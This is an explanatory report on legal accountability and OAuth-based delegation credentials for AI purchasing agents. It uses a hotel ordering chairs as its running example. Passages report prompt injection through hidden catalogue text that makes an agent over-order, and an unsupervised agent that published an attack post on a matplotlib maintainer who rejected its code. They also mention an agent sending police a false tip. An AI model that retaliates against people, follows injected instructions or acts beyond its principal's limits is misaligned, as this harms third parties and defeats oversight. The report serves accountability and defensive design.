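Other EU rules protect people affected by a decision, even if they never exchange a message with an AI. Suppose the hotel uses an agent to screen applicants for a receptionist's job. Nannini and colleagues list recruitment agents under both the AI Act's high-risk rules and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision.

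The duty to disclose depends on the same distinction. Under Article 13, the hotel must tell applicants about such automated decision-making when it collects their data, and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Under Article 15, an applicant can ask for this information later. These specific duties generally don't apply if a person at the hotel really makes the decision. So an applicant who reads a privacy notice that doesn't mention automated decisions may infer that a person will decide, as the furniture maker might from an unlabeled order.

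The Court of Justice has made it harder for companies to avoid these duties by having a person make the final decision. In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the German credit agency SCHUFA had calculated a score for a woman, and a bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise the applicant might be unable to exercise her rights against either company, because the bank would not know how the score worked and the agency would not count as having made a decision.

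If a recruitment firm's agent scores the hotel's applicants from 0 to 100, and the manager invites exactly those who score above 70, the firm may therefore owe the applicants an explanation. The manager's name on the rejection letters would not change this. The applicants' claim to an explanation is much weaker if she reads the applications and often departs from the ranking.

In February 2025 the Court added, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), that a person who asks must get an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a formula alone is not enough.

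As the Stibbe lawyers point out, the GDPR rule depends on who determines the outcome of a decision, while Article 50(1) of the AI Act depends on who communicates with the person. An agent can do one and a human the other. For example, an agent might send an applicant a properly labelled e-mail reporting a choice the manager made after reading every application. The manager might also write a personal letter, with no label, to report a rejection that the agent decided. The guidelines confirm that Article 50(1) does not affect data protection duties, so the applicant who gets the letter should still learn about the automated decision from the hotel's privacy notice.

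Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires deployers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include recruitment systems, to tell people that they are subject to such a system if it makes decisions about them or assists in making them. This duty applies however much a person contributed to the decision, so a hotel that uses such a system to help select staff must tell applicants even if a manager carefully makes the final choice. From this notice, applicants learn only that the hotel uses the system, not whether the manager followed it.

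This duty does not apply yet. It was due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The amendment did not change Article 50(1). It changed only paragraph 7 of Article 50, on codes of practice, and gave older systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output (official text, EUR-Lex). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) lists chatbot disclosure among the duties that kept their original date.

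Article 86 of the AI Act comes closest to a right to know about human involvement. If a decision based on a high-risk AI system significantly affects someone, they can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision. An honest answer would have to give some idea of what the manager did. The amendment did not delay Article 86, but it postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so people probably can't rely on the right before December 2027.

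For now, the amended Article 2(7) of the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), preserves the GDPR's rules apart from two narrow provisions on data processing. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR itself, including a rewording of Article 22 that would let a firm rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead.

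### Penalties

A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million that sells unlabelled purchasing agents would risk a fine of up to €60,000, while a company with a turnover of €10 billion would risk up to €300 million.

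National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The AI Office is responsible when the same company, or group of companies, makes both the agent and the general-purpose model behind it, so it should cover products like ChatGPT Agent. According to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026), national authorities can also require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days.

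Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, including the furniture maker. But it would first have to discover that the order came from an agent, which is difficult without a label. No fine under Article 50(1) seems to have become public in the first four months.

### American states and Singapore

American state laws on bots mostly address deception of consumers. California's 2018 law prohibits using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale, or to influence their vote. Clearly disclosing the bot protects its operator. The law defines a bot as an account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. Human involvement therefore matters here too, but the law sets no standard for review. If the operator writes a good share of the posts, the account may not count as a bot,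 even if nobody reads the rest.

Utah's law, as amended in 2025, requires businesses that use generative AI in consumer transactions to disclose it when the consumer clearly asks. Some licensed professionals must disclose it without being asked in high-risk interactions. Maine's 2025 law requires a notice if a reasonable consumer might otherwise believe they were dealing with a human. None of the three requires a statement about approval or supervision. The Utah and Maine laws would do little for a furniture maker selling to the agent's principal, because the furniture maker is not a consumer.

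Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the regulator IMDA issued in January 2026, is voluntary but recommends more disclosure. Under it, organisations should tell people who interact with their agents what the agents can do and which data they can access, and give them a human contact in case something goes wrong. A supplier given this information would know roughly what the hotel's agent could order and whom to call about it, but not whether anybody had approved the 40 chairs.

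## Who answers for what an agent does

A furniture maker may still get paid for the 40 chairs without learning whether anyone approved the order, as long as the law treats the order as the hotel's own. Lawyers use the term "attribution" for counting an agent's act as the act of a person or organisation. The oldest attribution rules belong to the law of agency, which courts developed for human representatives such as brokers and buyers.

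### When the buyer is a person

Suppose the hotel sends Vera, a freelance buyer, to order the chairs. Whether the maker can claim the €3,600 from her, from the hotel or from both depends on what she tells it. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, explain the rules through the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law from 2006. If Vera is entitled to buy for the hotel and nobody agrees otherwise, the rules work like this:

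| What Vera tells the maker | Legal term for the hotel | Who owes the €3,600 |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm ordering for the Hotel Miramar" | Disclosed principal | The hotel |
| "I'm ordering for a client" | Unidentified principal | The hotel and Vera |
| Nothing, so the maker thinks she is the customer | Undisclosed principal | Vera, and also the hotel if the maker finds out about it |

A seller has to judge whether the buyer can pay. The maker can't judge a client that Vera won't name, so the law lets it rely on Vera for payment as well. This also gives her a reason to name the hotel before she places the order, because she can then avoid the debt.

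Vera's actual authority is her right to buy for the hotel. It covers what the hotel told her to do and whatever else she reasonably understands it to want. Desai and Riedl give the example of a boss who tells an assistant that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. She probably had authority to choose FedEx, since the job was urgent and the boss had set no budget.

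Outsiders rarely hear such instructions, but apparent authority protects them. An agent has apparent authority when something the principal said or did leads the other side to reasonably believe that she may act for the principal. If the hotel has introduced Vera to its suppliers as its buyer, her order for €3,600 binds the hotel even if the manager privately told her last week to stop at €2,000. An agent's own claim is not enough, so a stranger who writes "I buy for the Hotel Miramar" cannot bind the hotel.

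If Vera has neither kind of authority and the hotel refuses to accept the order afterwards, she usually has to compensate the maker herself. By ordering in the hotel's name, she implicitly promised that she was allowed to.

### When the buyer is software

If the hotel replaces Vera with an AI purchasing agent, the maker loses its claim against her in all of these situations. Software is not a legal person, so it can't own money, owe a debt or be sued. The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

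Desai and Riedl think it is a mistake to treat software as a legal agent. Agency requires the consent of both parties, and software cannot give it. Agency law also disciplines human agents through the threat of lost pay and damages, which has no effect on a program.

Lawmakers could make software a legal person, as they did with companies. Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in a 2011 book that nothing would be gained by denying legal personality to artificial agents that wield significant executive power. Desai and Riedl object that companies would use it to limit their own liability. If the hotel's agent were a legal person, the maker could sue it, but unless the law also required the hotel to back the agent financially, the maker might win a judgment that the agent had no money to pay.

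So when an order comes from "an AI agent acting for a client", the maker has a claim only against a client it can't name. The company that sold the software does not automatically take Vera's place, because it did not order the chairs.

### Why agency law encourages disclosure without requiring it

Agency law does not require Vera to name the hotel, but if she doesn't, she risks having to pay for the chairs herself. Desai and Riedl conclude that the same law does not require anyone to disclose that an AI agent is acting, and "only encourages" disclosure.

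For software, even the encouragement seems weak. It works on Vera because she would otherwise owe the money herself, but a program would owe nothing. The hotel owes the €3,600 whether or not the agent names it, and the maker is less likely to collect if it doesn't know whom to bill. An honest hotel will give its name anyway because it wants the chairs delivered, but a dishonest one does better by staying hidden. In its guidelines, the European Commission tries to fill this gap by asking providers to design agents that name their principal.

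Desai and Riedl still think developers should train agents to identify themselves as agents. They argue that disclosure would address fears about secret activity and let a restaurant or hotel turn away an agent that performs badly or games the business's rules. They are less worried about authority and payment, which they believe online commerce already handles well. In one of their examples, an absent-minded historian asks an agent for a rare book and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a copy for $24 million, but the card company declines the payment because it exceeds her credit limit.

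The card company's check would help the furniture maker if the hotel paid by card when ordering, but not if it ordered by e-mail with payment due 30 days after delivery, as is common between businesses. Some of the protections in the paper also favour the buyer at the seller's expense. Desai and Riedl mention chargebacks, which let cardholders contest payments they have already made. A chargeback is one way a customer could disown an order after the maker has finished 40 chairs.

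### Contracts that no person has read

American law mostly rules out the argument that the hotel never agreed to buy anything because no person there saw the order. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that 49 states have adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that can act "without review or action by an individual". Under the act, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. A program can also form a contract with a person, for instance when the workshop owner clicks "accept" knowing that this will complete the deal.

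Under the Act, an automated message can form a contract only if both sides agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from their behavior. There must also be an offer and an acceptance under ordinary contract law. The maker would also have to show that the order came from the hotel. It may use any evidence, including the reliability of any security procedure the two firms used.

One rule in the Act protects people who make mistakes when dealing with a machine. If the owner types €9 a chair instead of €90 into a form run by the hotel's agent, and the form gives her no chance to correct it, she can escape the deal, provided she tells the hotel promptly and has not benefited from the mistake. The rule covers only errors by individuals, so the hotel could not use it to escape a deal because of its own agent's error.

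The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which takes effect only where a country enacts it. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed the steps that led to it. The parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they don't, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to carry them out, here the hotel.

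Under the model law, the maker also cannot rely on an order that the hotel could not reasonably have expected its agent to place, if the maker knew or should have known that the hotel did not expect it. If a 30-room hotel's agent orders 4,000 chairs, the maker should call the hotel before buying timber. But if the agent orders 44 chairs when the manager wanted 40, the maker has no reason to suspect a mistake and can hold the hotel to the full order.

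Under a rule like this, information about oversight could also count against the party that receives it. Suppose an unusual order includes the line "no person has approved this purchase". If the maker builds the chairs anyway, the hotel could argue that the maker had been warned.

### What courts and regulators say now

The best-known ruling on who answers for an AI system concerns a much smaller sum. In 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount later. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay.

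In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took Air Canada to be suggesting that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this idea because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

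Air Canada lost because it carelessly misinformed a customer who reasonably relied on what it said, which is a tort (a civil wrong) even without a contract. Nobody had to establish whether an employee had reviewed the chatbot's answer. But the decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave advice and did not buy or sell anything.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, takes a similar position. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate consumers. Businesses should tell customers that they are dealing with an AI if that might affect their decisions.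 The guidance also asks for a human to check the agent's work regularly, but it does not ask businesses to tell customers who that person is or what they check.

On 30 October 2026 the CMA and the regulators for financial services, data protection and communications published a joint statement through their shared forum, the DRCF. The statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), explains how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents, which run errands for individuals. When Meta launched such an agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November, the CMA (2026) repeated that consumer law applies to it as to any other product. Neely (2026) reports in *AI agents* that the data protection regulator's director of technology regulation has said an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

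New Zealand's Commerce Commission issued comparable guidance on 18 November. Its deputy chair said, "Using AI does not shift that accountability and responsibility" (News Wire, *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses*, 2026).

The consumer rules would help someone who buys a chair from the maker's own chatbot, but they do much less for the maker when it sells to another business's agent. The CMA is concerned with whether Meta treats Muse's users fairly, while a shop that receives an order from Muse has to rely mainly on contract law.

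Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that he wants to enforce existing consumer protection and product liability law before considering anything new. He regards talk of agents as if they were people as an attempt to shield companies. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, quotes him as saying that if "someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody asks what to do about the tool.

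Ferguson's comparison is convincing when the agent does what its user asked, but it helps little when the agent does something else, like the one that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan takes this to mean that companies will need logs of who authorised a task, which permissions the agent had and which limits the software enforced. The furniture maker would like to have this information before it buys timber, while the FTC would read the logs after something had gone wrong.

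### An agent that exceeds its authority

Suppose the hotel has set its agent a limit of €2,000 and the agent orders €3,600 of chairs anyway. If a court treats the agent as the hotel's instrument, the limit probably won't matter, just as a firm could hardly disown an order because someone had misconfigured its ordering system. If the court borrows from agency law instead, it will ask what the hotel led the maker to believe. The maker has a strong case if the order came from the hotel's own e-mail address after years of similar orders, and a much weaker one if the agent wrote from its provider's address and the hotel had never dealt with the maker before.

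A published limit can protect either side. A hotel that tells its suppliers about a €5,000 limit will find it hard to disown an order for €3,600, but it has a good defence against one for €7,000.

Responsibility is harder to assign when an outsider has tampered with the agent. Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns* describes a brief from a council of the ACM, a professional society for computing. According to the brief, language models cannot reliably tell legitimate content from malicious instructions hidden in it. For example, hidden text in an online catalogue could make the hotel's agent order 400 chairs. If the chair maker hid the text, it clearly should not profit. If a prankster did, both firms are innocent, but one of them has to bear the loss. The hotel seems the better candidate, since it chose the agent and could have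 required approval for large orders.

The hotel might then try to recover its loss from the software company or the developer of the underlying model. According to the brief, no case law settles which of them is responsible when an agent causes harm. The maker can leave that dispute to the others if it has a contract with the hotel. Someone with no contract, such as a company whose database the agent deletes, may first have to work out whom to sue. A March 2026 DRCF paper found a related problem among regulators, according to dig.watch's *The future of agentic AI*. Agents that work across several platforms can fall under data protection, competition, financial and online safety law at once, which exposes gaps between regulators.

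Some laws also depend on what a person intended. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, testified to the US Senate that American hacking law does not extend easily to agents, because it applies to people who access a computer intentionally. A company that deliberately sends its agent somewhere may meet that condition. In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity under the hacking statute over the Comet browser's undisclosed shopping on Amazon's site. If an agent breaks into a system that nobody sent it to, the victim may have trouble using this law even if they know which company ran the agent.

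### A principal that cannot pay or is out of reach

Even with a clear contract, the maker may not be paid in full. If the hotel goes bankrupt after the maker has built the chairs, the maker joins the other creditors and may receive a small fraction of its claim. If Vera had ordered the chairs without naming the hotel, the maker could have demanded the rest from her. With a software buyer, the maker has to protect itself beforehand by checking the hotel's credit, asking for a deposit or keeping ownership of the chairs until the hotel pays. It needs the hotel's name to check its credit, but it can ask any buyer for a deposit.

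Suing a foreign principal can be expensive. Between most EU countries, the maker could use the European Small Claims Procedure, which handles cross-border claims of up to €5,000, and then enforce the judgment where the hotel is. If the hotel is outside the EU, enforcement depends on that country's law and its treaties, and the maker could easily spend more than €3,600 on lawyers.

### An operator nobody can identify

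In February 2026, an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model operate a computer and online accounts. Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, closed the proposal because the project had reserved the task for human newcomers. The agent then looked into his background and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of guarding his own position.

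Shambaugh described the attack on his own blog, and the agent's operator later wrote to him anonymously. The operator called the agent a social experiment and said it was meant to find and fix bugs in scientific software. It had its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator usually answered its messages in a few words, and denied ordering the attack post or reading it before it was published. The agent kept running for about six days after that post appeared.

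If this account is true, no person approved the attack, but Shambaugh can't verify the account because he doesn't know who wrote it. The operator would probably have to answer for the post because they started the agent and left it unsupervised, although a defamation case could depend on how careless that was. Shambaugh would first need the operator's name. He could ask a court to make the platforms hand over the account details, but that costs money and may produce only a disposable e-mail address.

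Desai and Riedl expect people who misuse agents to have difficulty staying anonymous, because online services require accounts and often payment. The matplotlib case shows a weakness in that argument. The agent had accounts, and the companies that provided them may have known something about its operator, but the person it attacked did not.

Unidentified agents seem to be common in ordinary commerce too. Arkose Labs, which sells bot protection, found that 97.7% of the agent sessions it classed as legitimate carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented (Stojan, 2026, *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*). Arkose has a commercial interest in a high figure, and some of these agents may have identified themselves in ways it could not verify. In an earlier Arkose survey of 300 business leaders, only 26% were very confident that they could prove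 an agent had caused an incident, which is necessary before the incident can be attributed to anyone.

US Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. He also wants agents to behave like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first. The operator of MJ Rathbun would presumably not have registered it. The furniture maker could still use a registry to refuse unregistered agents or ask them to pay in advance. Volunteers like Shambaugh could refuse an unregistered agent's work, but that would not stop the agent from writing about them.

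### What the maker can recover

Suppose the hotel disowns the order after the maker has finished the chairs, and the maker manages to sell them elsewhere for €50 each. It receives €2,000 instead of €3,600, a loss of €1,600. How much it gets back depends on who placed the order:

- If the Hotel Miramar is solvent and nearby, the maker can claim the €1,600 whether or not a person approved the order. It may have to wait months and bear some legal costs.
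- If the hotel is bankrupt and pays its creditors 10%, the maker gets €160 and loses €1,440.
- If the agent never named its principal and the maker cannot find out who it was, the maker loses the whole €1,600.

Attribution therefore protects the maker well when a known, solvent buyer regrets what its agent did. It does not compensate the owner for the evenings she spends arguing with the hotel, or guarantee that she can pay her timber supplier in the meantime. People who never agreed to a deal can claim less. If the Philadelphia police had investigated the false tip, detectives would have lost hours on a real homicide case, and a payment from Anthropic months later would not have given them that time back.

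## Credentials that show whom an agent acts for and within what limits

The furniture maker can claim its €3,600 from the Hotel Miramar only if it can show that the order came from the hotel. The easiest way to let an agent buy from a supplier's web shop is often to give it the manager's password. The shop then receives an order from the hotel's account, as if the manager had placed it herself.

This is impersonation, even though the manager agreed to it, and it causes trouble for the hotel too. To stop the agent, she has to change her own password, and if 400 chairs arrive, the shop's records will show that she ordered them. The OpenID Foundation maintains widely used login standards. A paper written for it, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), argues for giving agents access "on behalf of" the user instead. The agent would prove what it is allowed to do, and the service could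 still tell it apart from the person it works for.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are in effect passwords for software. If five of the hotel's agents share one key, a supplier cannot tell which of them sent an order, and the hotel cannot block one without blocking all five.

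### From an ID to proof of delegation

One early remedy was to give the agent an ID. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, such as a single chat session, each linked to information about the system. Someone dealing with the system could look up its safety certifications, for example, or find out whom to contact after an incident. Such an ID would help the furniture maker identify the system, but it would not by itself show that a hotel had given the agent permission to buy chairs.

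South, Marro and colleagues (2025), including Chan, also address permissions in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. They want third parties to be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has given it the permissions it needs for what it is doing. These are the first three of the five facts the furniture maker wanted, which leaves out whether the person approved this order and whether anyone generally supervises the agent.

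The proposal uses three signed documents. The first identifies the user and comes from an ordinary login provider. The second describes the agent and can include its known limitations. The third is the delegation credential, in which the user gives the agent specific powers until a set time. It also contains a hash of each of the other two documents, which is a short value that changes if anyone alters the document. A fraudster therefore can't attach the hotel's delegation to a different agent.

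South and colleagues use an example to show the value of stating an agent's limits. In it, a doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's credentials. The portal gives the agent every record, including a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can only read text. It produces a diagnosis with the standard caveat that it did not use all the information, and the doctor overlooks the caveat. If the login had included the agent's limitations, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

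### One order, step by step

Engineers can build much of this on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a calendar app read someone's airline bookings without their airline password. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply the standard to agents. Its writers work for companies that include OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and the login company Okta.

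Suppose the furniture maker's web shop supports OAuth and the hotel has an account there. An order would go like this:

1. The purchasing agent sends the manager's browser to the shop's authorisation server, which handles logins and permissions.
2. She logs in, ideally with a passkey, which works only on the genuine website. The server shows her what the agent is asking for, "furniture orders of up to €5,000 each for the Hotel Miramar", and she agrees.
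3. The server sends the agent a one-time code through her browser. The agent returns the code and proves its own identity with a secret key. It never has her password.
4. The server issues a signed access token to the agent.
5. The agent attaches the token to its order for 40 chairs at €90, and the shop's order system checks it.

The token is a short list of fields, most of them with abbreviated names:

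| Field | Content | What the order system checks |
|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | The shop's authorisation server | The signature matches that server's public key |
| sub (subject) | The Hotel Miramar's account | This customer may order |
| client_id | The purchasing agent | The shop accepts orders from this agent |
| aud (audience) | The shop's order system | The token is meant for this system |
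| scope | Furniture orders of up to €5,000 | The order is for furniture and €3,600 is within the limit |
| exp (expiry) | 3 p.m. today | It is not yet 3 p.m. |

An order for €7,000 would fail the scope check however the agent justified it. (In practice the scope field usually holds only a short label such as "orders", and a sum of money goes into an extension for detailed permissions.)

Some tokens name the agent in a field called "act", for actor, rather than in client_id. This format comes from an OAuth extension for exchanging one token for another. A token with the hotel under "sub" and the agent under "act" shows that the agent is acting for the hotel. If the token named only the hotel, the agent would be impersonating the hotel to the shop.

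Both fields identify a piece of software, but neither marks it as an AI. The shop has to find out elsewhere what kind of software it is, which is a good reason for the separate agent document that South and colleagues propose.

Kasselman and colleagues describe ways to tie credentials to a secret key, so that the agent must sign each request. A copied token, like those Claude Mythos 5 found, is then useless without the key. They also say that the language model must never have access to the credentials. The software around the model attaches them, so hidden text in a furniture catalogue can't make the model reveal them. The text could still make the model order the wrong chairs, and the software would attach a valid token to that order.

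Tokens work only if the recipient has a system that can read them. A furniture maker that takes orders by e-mail would gain nothing from them, and the Philadelphia police's tip form had no place to put one. Agents that operate a web browser are also a problem because, as South points out, they click through pages made for people and so bypass the controls that services put on access by software.

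### When the hotel has its own login system

In this example, the shop issued the token itself, so it didn't have to rely on anyone else to confirm who the manager was. If the hotel has 60 suppliers, though, logging in to each one becomes tedious for the manager. The hotel would rather have its own server issue a credential for the agent that every supplier accepts.

*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (Schwenkschuster, 2026) sets out how to carry an authorisation from one organisation's systems to another's, and *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) explains the steps for software developers. When a hotel's agent orders from a furniture maker, it requests a short-lived signed grant from the hotel's server, addressed to the maker's server. The maker's server checks the grant and, if it accepts grants from the hotel's server, issues its own token. The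 shop then knows who originally authorised the order and that the hotel's server confirmed the authorisation.

But the furniture maker has to decide which servers to accept. A fraudster could register a web address that looks like the Hotel Miramar's, run a server there and sign valid grants. The signature would prove that the grants came from that address, but not that the address belongs to a hotel or that the hotel pays its bills. For a first order from a stranger, the maker still needs other evidence, such as an entry in a company register or a phone call to a number it found for itself.

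### When the agent hires other agents

The hotel's purchasing agent might hand the transport to a freight agent, which in turn hires a packing agent. Otsuka and colleagues state the rule for such chains: each delegation must narrow the set of permitted actions and never widen it. Otherwise an agent at the end of the chain could do things that the manager never authorised. For the chairs, the powers might shrink like this:

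| Who delegates | To whom | What for | Most it may spend on transport and packing | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Purchasing agent | Furniture and its delivery | €400 | 30 June |
| Purchasing agent | Freight agent | Delivery of these 40 chairs | €250 | 12 June |
| Freight agent | Packing agent | Packing of these 40 chairs | €80 | 10 June |

If the packing agent asks the furniture maker for special packing at €200, the maker should refuse, even though the manager's own limit was €400, because the limit at any point in the chain is the smallest one so far. If the freight agent had granted the packing agent €600, a careful checker would reject the grant, since the freight agent's own limit was only €250.

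Narrowing the limit at each step does not keep total spending within the budget. Suppose the purchasing agent hires two freight agents and gives each of them €250. Both grants are below €400, so both pass the check, but together the freight agents can spend €500. Somebody has to keep a running total. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a product from their company, ChainIT, that reserves part of the budget before each payment so that two simultaneous requests cannot spend the same money.

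The existing token format handles chains of delegation poorly. It allows one "act" field inside another, so a token can record that the purchasing agent passed the job to the freight agent. However, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the earlier names are only informational. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the field records who took part but not what limits applied at each step. The server also writes the field without signed confirmation from the agent that delegated the work. The furniture maker could read in such a token that the packing agent works for the freight agent, but not that it may spend only €80. Liu and colleagues propose adding a field for the whole chain, including the limits.

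In practice, sub-agents often skip delegation. According to IETF meeting notes from July 2026, one engineer described sub-agents that use the credentials of the agent that started them, so every request appears to come from that agent.

Another participant at the July meeting cautioned that powers do not always narrow when work passes between organisations. The notes don't give his reasons, but the freight agent could be an example. It may belong to a haulage company and have access to that company's lorry schedule, which the hotel never had. The rule therefore makes sense only for powers that come from the hotel, such as spending its money.

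### How far the standards have got

Most of these documents come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit a draft to it. If there is enough interest, a working group adopts the draft and revises it, and a steering group eventually decides whether to publish it as a standard. A draft lapses after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. In the second half of 2026 the main pieces stood as follows:

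| Status | Work | What the furniture maker could get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Published standards | OAuth 2.0 and its token exchange extension | A token that names the hotel and one agent, with limits |
| Approved, awaiting publication in August | Schwenkschuster's chaining draft | A token based on the word of the hotel's own server |
| Working-group draft | The successor to the draft by Kasselman and colleagues | Agents built on a common set of existing standards |
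| Individual proposals | The drafts by Liu and colleagues and Prasad and colleagues | A checkable record of a whole chain of agents |

In June one engineer welcomed the draft in the third row but said it felt like a "shopping list of standards" because it did not make clear how the parts fit together, according to minutes from the IETF (2026). In July the draft was proposed for adoption by the working group on software identity. Several people supported adoption, and one objected that the draft blurred definitions. By September the group had adopted it and replaced it with a version under the group's name. Since the draft's purpose is to combine existing standards, finishing it will not by itself solve the problem of chains.

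There are many proposals for such credentials. The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record that George Fletcher, an engineer in the OAuth group, had used Claude to help count the drafts on agents and delegation and found 32 in six months. Seven dealt with the mechanics of delegation. Fletcher thought the group needed something more capable than the "sub" and "act" fields. But he also thought nobody could read all the drafts, and he worried that the same three people would do all the work. A furniture maker that pays a developer to support one of the seven today might well choose one that nobody else will use.

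Outside the IETF, the work is mostly still being planned. The OpenID Foundation paper sets out problems and recommendations but is not a standard. In the United States, the cybersecurity centre of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper in February 2026. *AuthZ Sharing for Agents* (Diaconu, 2026) describes it as a proposal for a demonstration project that would apply existing standards, including OAuth, to agents. Otsuka and colleagues surveyed the field in April and found no implementation guidance in the concept paper. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, also began an agent standards initiative in February.

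The digital identity wallets that the European Union is building could carry these credentials, as the Commission's guidelines mention. Member states have to provide the wallets, which are apps in which people keep signed electronic documents such as proof of identity. The hotel manager could keep in her wallet a signed statement that she may buy for the hotel, and derive the agent's delegation from it. The draft charter for the OAuth group (IETF, 2026) includes keeping the group's credential formats compatible with the wallet.

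Otsuka and colleagues note, however, that the wallets are designed for citizens. A wallet normally needs its owner's approval before it shares a document. If the manager had to give approval every time the agent contacted a supplier, the agent could not compare sixty suppliers overnight. She could instead let the wallet share documents without asking her, but that would be a standing authorisation, and the supplier would need to know this to interpret what it received.

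### What it costs to reveal a limit

Including a budget in the token can hurt the buyer, unlike the information discussed so far, which helps everyone. Suppose the manager lets the agent spend at most €4,000 on the 40 chairs, and the furniture maker would accept €3,600. If the maker can read the limit in the token, it can ask for €100 a chair instead of €90, and the hotel would pay €400 (11%) more for the same chairs.

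Competing quotes limit how much the maker can raise its price. If the agent has a quote of €3,700 for equally good chairs from another supplier, the maker can add only about €100 before it loses the order. Revealing a budget is therefore most expensive for custom work, which few suppliers can quote for. A general limit of €5,000 an order reveals less, since the hotel did not set it with these chairs in mind. But suppliers can still guess from it how high a bill can go before anyone at the hotel looks at it.

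The maker only needs confirmation that the agent may pay the agreed price, and doesn't need to know the ceiling. Selective disclosure lets the holder of a signed credential reveal some of its statements and hide the others, and the signature can still be checked. South and colleagues count this among the main advantages of verifiable credentials, a format from the World Wide Web Consortium. The IETF's OAuth group has been working on a version of selective disclosure for its own tokens.

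Here is one way to use it for a budget:

1. The hotel's server writes 100 statements, one for each €100 step up to €10,000. Each one answers whether the agent may pay that price for the chairs. The first 40 answers are yes and the other 60 are no.
2. It adds a different random number to each statement, computes a hash of each, and signs the list of 100 hashes.
3. The agent gives the signed list to the furniture maker, who sees only meaningless characters.
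4. Once they have agreed on €3,600, the agent reveals the statement for that price, "€3,600: yes", with its random number.
5. The maker computes the hash of this statement and finds it in the signed list.

The maker now knows that the hotel permits a price of €3,600, but not whether it would permit €3,700. The random numbers prevent the maker from hashing a guess such as "€4,000: yes" and checking whether the result is in the list. The 60 negative answers are also necessary, because the length of a list of only 40 hashes would reveal the ceiling.

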